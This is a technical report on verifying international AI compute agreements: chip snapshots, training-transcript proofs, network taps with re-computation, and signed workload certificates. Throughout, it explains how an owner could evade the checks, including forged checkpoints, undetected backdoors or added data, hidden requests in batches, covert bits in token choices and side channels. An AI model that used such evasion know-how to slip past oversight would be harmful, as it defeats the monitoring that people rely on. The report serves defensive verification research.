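Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, a projected figure for a model with a trillion parameters. The run lasts a year, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the inspectors come every 30 days and want a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so the run takes 1.47 million chip-days. Over 365 days, that requires 4,027 chips, or 4.03 per cent of the total.

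Over 30 days, the chance that a chip in the run takes at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.83 per cent chance of containing evidence. The chance of finding nothing in n inspections is (1 − 0.0383)^n, which falls to 10 per cent when n is about 59. The last factor in the formula, Tm / T, spreads these 59 inspections over the year, at about five a month.

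Shavit's table gives 60, which is 59.01 rounded up. The table's caption gives the run length as 30 days, but the numbers fit a 365-day run with checks every 30 days.

A training run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would need only ten H100s for a year. To find one of those ten among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 of them a year, almost a quarter of the total. The scheme therefore suits rules about the largest models.

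The owner gains little by changing the length of the run. If it used 403 chips for ten years, the inspectors would have ten times as long to find one of them, and the chance of detection would fall only from 90 to 89.6 per cent. If it used 49,000 chips for one month, nearly half of its chips would contain evidence, and that month's five inspections would have a 96 per cent chance of finding some.

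These figures apply only to runs of at least 2R operations, twice the limit. A snapshot from the first R operations does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped training there. A verifier that finds this too lenient can set the limit at half the level that worries it, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. A lower limit also gives it a better chance of catching a run before the model is finished. This matters because the owner can copy a finished model without leaving a trace.

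### Inspectors for the whole world

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, particularly if a government told them to. An international verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Detecting such a run would require inspecting 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

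When the run uses only a small share of the world's chips, the number of inspections depends on the stock's total computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, two-thirds of what Shavit assumed, so the same run would now take about 154 inspectors. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table applies the formula to runs of different sizes, with the same assumptions as before.

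| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, worldwide | Inspectors worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 4.9 million | 4,900 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 59 | 12,000 | 12 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 15,900 | 14 | 3,100 | 3 |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year and the limit stayed near 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would need about 460 inspectors after one year and 1,400 after two. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit meant to stop a particular capability would have to keep falling. If the agreement covered only the largest runs at any given time, a few inspectors could do the sampling, although they would also need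 engineers to analyse what they found.

Most of the inspections would be at a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents then. Monitoring those chips for a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 260 inspections a year.

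### From a hash to a training transcript

A hash from one chip does not show which model the shard belonged to, how large the model was or what data it was trained on. To learn this, the verifier needs the training transcript, which consists of the program and settings, including the random seed (the number from which the program generates all its random choices); the training data, in the order the chips used it; and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights that the owner saved during training.

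The owner would not want to hand any of this over. Shavit therefore proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides guard and that has no connection to the outside world. The check goes as follows:

1. The owner reports the snapshot hashes from its chips, together with hashes of the matching transcripts.
2. The inspectors compare the reported snapshot hashes with those on the chips they have selected, and choose which parts of the transcripts to test.
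3. The owner loads the actual data, settings and checkpoints into the trusted cluster, which hashes them and confirms that they match the hashes reported earlier.
4. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow, and compares the result with the shard from the snapshot.
5. If the transcript passes, the cluster runs agreed programs to check the rules, for example by adding up the operations or testing the final model for dangerous abilities. The verifier learns only whether the owner passed.

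The comparison in step 4 cannot use hashes, because parallel chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run and even a tiny difference produces a different hash. The cluster uses the hash only to confirm that the owner has supplied the real shard. It then measures the distance between that shard and the recomputed one and accepts the transcript if the distance is below an agreed tolerance.

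The owner has to keep transcripts even for small training runs that the agreement allows, because without a transcript the verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a small model or a large one. Each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. The trusted cluster also has to grow with the number of chips the owner runs. To repeat 1 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips, it would need about 1,000 chips of the same kind. Shavit thinks owners would accept an extra cost of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

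### Proof-of-learning and forged transcripts

The idea of repeating selected segments of training comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed it as a way to prove ownership of a model. Whoever trained the model can show the checkpoints that led to it, which a thief who copied only the final weights would not have. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks that the result is close to the later one. A thief would have to invent a plausible history ending in exactly those weights, which the paper argues is hard because training is difficult to run backwards.

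A verifier using spot checks has to repeat far more segments to catch a small falsification than a large one. If an owner falsified 5 per cent of 1,000 segments, a verifier that repeated 45 randomly chosen segments would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a false one. If the owner falsified only one segment, the verifier would have to repeat 900 segments for the same chance.

Researchers soon showed that some of these early proofs could be faked. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that faking them could take little computation, and cites an argument that the weaknesses are systemic and that removing them depends on a better theoretical understanding of training.

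Monitoring an agreement is harder than proving ownership of a model. A thief does not know the model's true training history and wants to spend less than the original training cost. A state that has broken an agreement knows that history, because it did the training, and may be willing to pay twice the cost to hide it. Monitoring therefore requires a stronger guarantee, which Shavit calls proof-of-training-transcript. Shavit left finding an efficient and provably secure method to later research.

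Shavit suggests three ways to make forgery harder. First, the rules can require every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed, so an owner cannot present the second half of a long run as a separate short one. Second, the owner can commit to its data and settings before training begins by having the chips record their hash. The owner does not yet know which weights the snapshots will capture, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to them. Third, the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, because the owner has to commit to its transcript before seeing them.

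### What Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud turned some of these ideas into working tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models.

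One of their tools ties the order of the training data to the data themselves. The owner hashes every item, joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d1) || H(d2) || … || H(dn) || random number)

This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data. If the owner later claimed to have used a different dataset, even one that differed by a single bit, the seed would change, giving a completely different data order that the checkpoints would not fit.

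To see whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order, the researchers used an effect they had noticed in language models. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text better than comparable texts it has not seen. They measured this as

M = average error on unseen texts − error on the text in question

In an honest transcript, M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text, and then slowly declines. If the owner never used the text, M has no such peak. The verifier can test 1 per cent of the data this way with about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training.

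The test exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints or claimed data the owner had not used. Combined with the seed and the repetition of selected segments, it countered every attack on proof-of-learning published by then. It could not reveal undeclared data, because the verifier cannot measure M for a text it does not have. Repeating a segment did reveal such data, even when the owner had added only 5 per cent extra data of another kind. But the verifier has to pick the right segment, so, as Choi and colleagues concede, an owner who added a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection. Small changes to the weights, such as a hidden back door, would also go unnoticed.

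This gap is a serious problem for an agreement between states, but it does not make one unworkable. An owner who wanted to exceed a limit on computation would have to hide a large amount of training, which the tests are best at detecting. Teaching a permitted model a forbidden skill might take only a small amount of extra data, which would be harder to detect.

### Methods from 2026

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that their method reliably detects added data, which the memorisation test cannot do. The trainer's computer records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update, and the system repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. A trainer who falsified 230 updates would have about a 90 per cent chance of being caught. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method made training at most 19 per cent slower, close to the figure that Shavit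 thought owners would resist.

Liu and Sharma's software runs on the trainer's own machine. They disguise its code to protect it, and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a public ranking of academic models, their main application. But a state has engineers who could spend months reverse-engineering the program, so an agreement would need protected hardware instead.

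Other methods involve different compromises. *OVIG* (2026) also repeats the training between committed checkpoints, but does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running averages that many training programs keep alongside the weights. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier does its own training run to measure how much honest runs differ, which would be very expensive for the largest models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method for older graphics processors without security features. A protected main processor repeats randomly chosen steps, but can check only a few because it is much slower than the graphics processor.

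A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would remove the need for a trusted cluster, since the verifier could check it without seeing the data, but current methods are slow. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a single update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation, in an amount that does not depend on the number of training steps. It shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. This could support a rule about a model's abilities, but it would not reveal how much computation or what data the owner had used.

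### Chips and work that the scheme does not cover

AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. Schools and small laboratories might also find the rules too burdensome. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the verifier could confirm only that no forbidden training had taken place on the others. If 5 per cent of an owner's 100,000 chips were exempt, those 5,000 would be enough for the run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in the example above.

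The chipmaker could also collude with the owner and sign firmware that contains a hidden way to turn the snapshots off. Joint signing would let the verifier inspect the firmware first, but that inspection would not reveal a hidden function in the chip's circuits. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any check built into the chip. They still think such checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they offer the clearest view of what a chip does.

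In 2023 Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The number of chips that are hard to trace has since grown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

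Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such advanced chips in 2023. The directory would work for new chips, but the verifier would still have to search for old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. That many H100s could complete the example run in about a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, a common rate in training. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

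Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, creates a further difficulty. A model produces answers or actions, a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The training data do not exist until the model has produced them, so the owner cannot commit to them at the start. Shavit acknowledged that his method did not extend to this case, and Choi and colleagues acknowledged the same of theirs. An owner could record the answers as they appeared, and a verifier could then check that each update followed from the recorded answers. But the verifier would also have to check that the model had produced those answers, since otherwise the owner could insert text from a forbidden source.

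Computation is also moving from training to inference, the use of a finished model. Snapshots can partly monitor inference. A chip that serves a finished model keeps the same weights for weeks, so each snapshot gives the same hash, which the verifier can compare with that of an approved model. The hash does not show what users asked the model to do or how long it ran on each problem. Ansari lists inference among the ways around a limit on training, because a developer can make a model more capable by using more computation for each answer. Another way is to train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computation.

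Shavit also assumed that the largest runs would need specialised chips with very fast connections. The scheme can handle a run spread over several data centres, as long as the chips in all of them take snapshots, but it does not cover consumer graphics cards. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still far smaller than the leading ones, but the methods reduce the need for the fast connections that distinguish monitored chips.

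Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that snapshots on individual chips could be ready in one to five years. They thought the method was worth trying even on existing chips, because a record from each chip would be harder to falsify than one the data centre keeps for all of them. In April 2026, Ansari classified proof of training, including Shavit's scheme, as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

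## Hashes of data-centre network traffic with later re-computation: a 2026 proposal

Shavit's snapshots come from firmware inside each AI chip, so the verifier has to trust the chip's secure boot, its private key and the company that made it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes using hash commitments without relying on secure boot in the AI chips. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk.

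Under the proposal, simple devices on the network cables would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. Only the hashes would leave the building, and the owner would keep the data. Later the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner would send the matching data to a sealed room on site. Computers in the room would repeat the calculations, check them against the agreement's rules and send out only an agreed answer.

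Cankaya designed the system for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate to break the agreement, and the verifier's government and companies try to steal the owner's secrets. The hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Counting operations would not reveal it, because a forbidden request takes as much computation as a permitted one. The verifier therefore needs a record of each piece of work, including its input and output text.

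### One request from capture to audit

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The chips that answer it belong to a pod of a few hundred, which is large enough for the chips to exchange their heaviest traffic without leaving the pod. Capture goes as follows:

1. The question enters the pod over a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that receives a copy of the traffic. The answer leaves over the same cable.
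2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It cannot tell where a question or an answer begins, and the stream also contains file transfers, maintenance sessions and other users' requests.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the verifier receive the same hashes. Each side records the arrival time itself. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
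4. The owner hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results, to confirm that the tap sent only correct hashes.
5. The owner stores the data and writes a manifest, which lists the piece of work that each run of hashes belongs to.

The audit can come at any time while the owner still has the data:

1. The verifier sends its chosen hashes into the audit room over a one-way link.
2. The owner supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
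3. Each side's computer hashes the data, compares the results with the chosen hashes and reassembles the question and the answer.
4. Each computer runs the declared model again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Software checks the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose. Another AI model could make the second judgement.
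6. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they found no violation, the result could consist of nothing more than the chosen hashes.

An owner that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the audit outright. If the data match but repeating the calculation gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the work or something may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate. They also have to investigate when their computers disagree with each other. Because someone could rig a computer to disagree and so leak one bit of secret information to the verifier, the sides would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

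Hashing each answer separately would let the verifier ask for a particular one, but the tap would then need enough logic to recognise an answer, and more logic gives an attacker more to exploit. Hashing fixed groups of packets avoids this, but the groups must be long or include random data from the owner, because a short standard message could be guessed from its hash.

The owner also has to store the traffic. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. At 6,000 tokens per request and four bytes per token, the fleet would produce about 400 terabytes of text a day. A month of text would fill roughly 600 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Cankaya's cost estimate allows for total traffic up to 100 times larger than the text, which would fill about 60,000 disks a month. Nobody has published measurements of the traffic entering and leaving an AI data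 centre.

### Shared glass and separate processors

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust, given the record of treaty electronics. Researchers have also shown that a factory can hide a function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This change adds no parts and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

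In the proposal, each side therefore trusts only processors that it supplied itself, and the parts that both must trust contain no processor. The most important of these parts is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. A one-way link is almost as simple, with a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. If an inspector doubts a component, the two sides can swap it for a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

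The owner can read every hash the tap sends, but the tap could still hide information in the exact timing or colour of its light. To remove any hidden information, the owner passes the hashes through a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends in batches or at random times. The gateway could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's tap for comparison.

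Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommended keeping the tap's logic simple enough for inspectors to examine and leaving complicated checks to other machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) then worked out a design in which processors that are not mutually trusted check the tap's hashes. The design is meant to make it infeasible for an owner to smuggle the results of undeclared work out through the tapped cables.

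The audit room would contain at least three small computer clusters: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They should have different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all three could defeat the comparison.

Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each side would therefore pair such a chip with a small, simple processor. The simple processor would give the AI chip the model and the question but not the recorded answer, so a corrupted AI chip could not copy the answer and would have to do the calculation. This precaution would fail if the owner, which supplies the model and the question, hid the answer inside them.

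### How random checks deter cheating

Cankaya's case for the design assumes a covert adversary, the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's term for one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times what it stood to gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent would be enough. A state that must stay undetected cannot keep trying until something works, as an open attacker can, because it loses as soon as one attempt fails. Cankaya concedes that the state could first rehearse on a replica of the system.

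The chance of detection follows the same calculation as in Shavit's chip inspections. With 3,000 random checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner that falsifies one record in a thousand. Larger data centres need no more checks, because the chance depends on the share of false records, not the size of the site.

But in a larger data centre, the same share means more forbidden requests. One in a thousand is 17 million a day for a fleet that handles 17 billion. If the owner made only 1,000 forbidden requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of finding one on a given day, and about 6 per cent over a year. The method is therefore good at detecting a banned model in wide use, but poor at detecting rare misuse, such as a small team asking for help with a weapon.

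The system should also be quick to install, because it leaves the AI chips unchanged and can in principle use parts already on the market. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, for example, used 60 commercial devices to copy and record its network traffic in Frankfurt. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. The verifier could also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to evade later software as well as the software in use at the time.

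### Why the same calculation can give different numbers

The audit repeats a calculation and compares the results, but these can differ because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

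An AI chip adds thousands of numbers by splitting them into groups and summing the groups in parallel. Its software chooses the grouping partly by batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together, which changes with demand. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted these numbers by up to about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. Differences this small rarely matter to a user, but they stop the hashes from matching.

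They can also change the text. A language model writes one token at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide between them. The tokens after it may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the token it rated most likely, and produced 80 different answers.

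### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this variation is predictable. Seven types of Nvidia data-centre GPU each gave identical results in ten repeated runs under fixed conditions. The number of requests in a batch affected the results, but the content of the other requests did not. The only true randomness appeared in some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, and it came from parallel parts of the chip adding to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

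An owner that avoids this operation can make its work exactly repeatable by recording five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- the way it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The verifier does not need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The program reproduced the results of four GPU types bit for bit for one of the two main building blocks of the model's layers. It also exactly matched 71 million intermediate values from an A100 for the other block, attention. The test of the complete 36-layer model covered only texts of 32 and 250 tokens on an A100.

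With a 100-token text on an H100, the program got 37.9 per cent of the values in one step wrong, because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the program did not imitate. The program also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most leading models.

The cost depends mainly on how many requests the verifier checks and how long they are. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, so repeating 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens takes

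2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 = 3.8 × 10^18 operations

Three large server processors could do this in a day at 60 per cent of their top speed. Cankaya expects imitating GPU rounding to multiply the work by at least ten, which would require about 30 processors. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the paper's figure is 275 processors, which assumes full speed and excludes this overhead. At 60 per cent of top speed, it would be about 460, or 4,600 with a tenfold overhead. A state could afford that many, but they would not fit in the three racks that Cankaya thinks might be enough for an audit room.

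Exact repetition matters because an owner could hide undeclared requests in a batch. When Cankaya repeated an A100's work directly on an H100, differences between the chips hid the effect of batch size, but a change in how the weights were compressed produced a difference about 27 times the background level. An exact check can reveal a false batch size, but not always. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. An owner that knew when these cases occurred could use them to add hidden requests.

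Developers can also choose software that gives the same output at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced the work a chip could do by about 20 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports little loss with its V4 model. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service built on exactly repeatable inference, in which anyone can settle a dispute by rerunning the request and checking whether the outputs match. Software of this kind makes audits simpler, but it removes any trace of the batch size from the output. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves the trace.

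Training is harder to repeat exactly because it uses more of the operations whose order can vary. In November, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reported repeating 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The special arithmetic slowed training by about 9 to 13 per cent. With results like these, Shavit's trusted cluster could compare hashes instead of measuring the difference between two sets of weights. But the largest test needed only 64 gigabytes of memory, less than one H100 has, so it is weak evidence about runs spread over thousands of chips.

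### Checks that tolerate small differences

Other researchers accept small differences between the two computations and check whether rounding alone could explain them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint that, unlike a cryptographic hash, changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. Each record takes 258 bytes, and recording adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. The verifier then runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the values.

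The check allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 differences. There were at least 67 when the researchers secretly altered the prompt and at least 125 when they used another model, so the method made no errors in these tests. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the method's use in training a model on strangers' computers, where checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

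TOPLOC shows that the declared model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run that answer through the declared model to get the right fingerprint. TOPLOC also distinguishes 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic by only a small margin.

The method that Karvonen and colleagues developed checks the choice of tokens as well. A model gives each possible next token a score, s. The software then adds a random number, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, honest choices can differ only because of rounding. For the provider's token p and the verifier's token v, the method computes

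D = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_p + T × g_p)

D is zero if both chose the same token, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs, and small if the two tokens were almost tied. A high average D suggests that the provider ran something else.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With the false-alarm rate held to 1 per cent, it could distinguish a model secretly compressed to 4-bit weights from the declared model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of the model's working memory to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 with the largest model when the verifier had to allow for several types of chip. A second version, which compares compressed internal values, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but like TOPLOC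 it does not check whether the model chose the words.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) requires the provider to prove cryptographically, for randomly chosen requests, how far its numbers were from those of the declared model. An auditor allows some deviation and looks for a suspicious pattern over many requests.

These methods suit customers who worry that a provider is saving money by using a cheaper model. A state may instead want to hide secrets in the answers to send them out, much as Simmons feared could happen with signatures. If two tokens in every hundred offer a choice between two near-equal candidates, an answer of 1,000 tokens could carry about 20 hidden bits, and a million answers could carry about 2.5 megabytes. A check that tolerates small differences limits how much can be hidden this way, but only a check that requires an exact match removes the choice between tokens.

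Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, and Cankaya keeps them as a second plan. One such system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests were false. But zkLLM reveals the model's architecture, and its result would not match the recorded output exactly because it works with whole numbers and does not reproduce a GPU's rounding.

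### False alarms, guards and hidden sites

A mismatch may mean that the owner cheated, that the checking software has a fault, or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, and the mismatch alone does not show which. An owner who can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has little to fear from detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

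At 3,000 checks a day, a tolerant check with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms daily. Reducing that to one a year would require a rate of about one in a million. Exact checks should produce fewer false alarms, but would not eliminate them. Repeating the check would probably remove an error made in the audit room, but a bit flipped during the original calculation would stay in the record and look like a false statement by the owner.

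Cankaya proposes extensive testing to learn which errors are common. The sides would also agree in advance on a procedure in which the owner discloses more at each stage until they can attribute the mismatch to a fault or to cheating. Cankaya does not specify this procedure and calls it partly a political question.

Another objection is the need for guards. Since nobody trusts the AI chips, the site needs guards or cameras, sensors and unannounced inspections to stop the owner from sending data past the taps by hidden cable, radio or power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for such defences would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the chips they protect. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that would be less than $3 million, excluding the guards' wages.

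Cankaya aims to keep hidden signals below a few thousand bits per second, because blocking them completely would be much harder. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to smuggle out. But the same channel could carry some 60 tokens of text per second, enough to answer secret questions continuously. The audit room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the owner's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

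Cankaya leaves open where an owner with several data centres should put the audit rooms. A room at each site would keep secret data in the building, but every additional room is another place where the verifier might steal it. A single shared room would be easier to guard, but the owner would have to send encrypted secrets to it from the other sites. It is also hard to decide where to put the taps for large training runs, because these span many pods. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or cover its internal cables, which carry so much data that the taps could probably hash only random samples.

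Like Shavit's snapshots, the taps do not help with data centres the verifier does not know about. Cankaya says that finding hidden sites is essential but outside the proposal's scope, and that the solutions are more political than technical.

### What engineers have built

Parts of the system exist as prototypes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Ulyssean built a prototype network tap in 2025 and the engineering company Amodo Design built one in 2026. The post also examines a simpler alternative that limits or measures how much data moves between chips without recording its content. This may be enough to tell training from inference.

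Amodo has also graded progress on the whole approach. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the methods for repeating calculations have advanced considerably, but most of the work needed to turn them into a usable system is behind schedule, including the security of the checking computers, proof that engineers have installed the taps correctly, and physical security. Nobody has started organised attempts to break the re-computation system. *Fides*, an open-source project that tests some of the software, lists only four of Amodo's 17 areas of work as active.

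Cankaya adds that researchers have largely worked out how to hash traffic at full network speed, but knows of no commercial product that does it. The system also needs a filter to remove hidden signals from packet headers and timing. The most advanced filter so far is a reprogrammed network switch. Nobody has yet built one in fixed hardware, which would be harder to tamper with.

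## Workload certificates and guarantee processors: AI hardware that reports or refuses work

A network tap records what enters and leaves a group of AI chips, so the verifier has to infer what the chips computed. Hardware that records the computation itself would leave less room for error. Two designs from 2025 take this approach. In the first, by Baker and colleagues, every AI chip signs a certificate for each piece of work it does. In the second, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a processor beside the AI chip monitors its work and can block any that breaks the rules.

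### A certificate for every workload

A workload certificate is a signed statement of how a chip produced a result. It might state that a model came from certain code and training data, or that an answer came from a certain model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on limited versions by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's system, keys inside a server's processors sign a record of the software that started, and another key signs the code and data loaded afterwards. A developer could use this record to prove how it trained one model. But the developer could also train a forbidden model on the same machine without the recording software, leaving no record.

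Baker and colleagues want certificates that the prover cannot leave out. Their design relies on permanent secure boot, which ensures that the chip always runs system software that issues certificates. Many chips let the owner turn secure boot off, so the maker would have to remove that option with a firmware update. Alternatively, the chip could have a counter that goes up with every clock cycle it runs without approved firmware. A training run would then go roughly as follows:

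1. The prover loads its program and declares, in a fixed format, whether the work is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the model weights, the training data and any user data.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data that the chips process.
3. It checks the agreed rules, for example by running a safety test on the model. For both checks, it can instead put the evidence into the certificate, and the verifier can test that evidence later on protected hardware.
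4. The chip signs the certificate and adds one to a count that the owner cannot reset.

The count reveals missing certificates. If a chip reports issuing 412 certificates and the prover hands over 409, the prover has withheld three. The verifier can also compare the certificates with the time the chips were running. 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are enough for about 970 chips to have done unreported work all month.

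A prover might also connect approved chips to altered ones that issue no certificates. To prevent this, the approved chips could check one another's credentials before exchanging data, or the main processor could list every chip in the certificate.

### How a certificate identifies the weights

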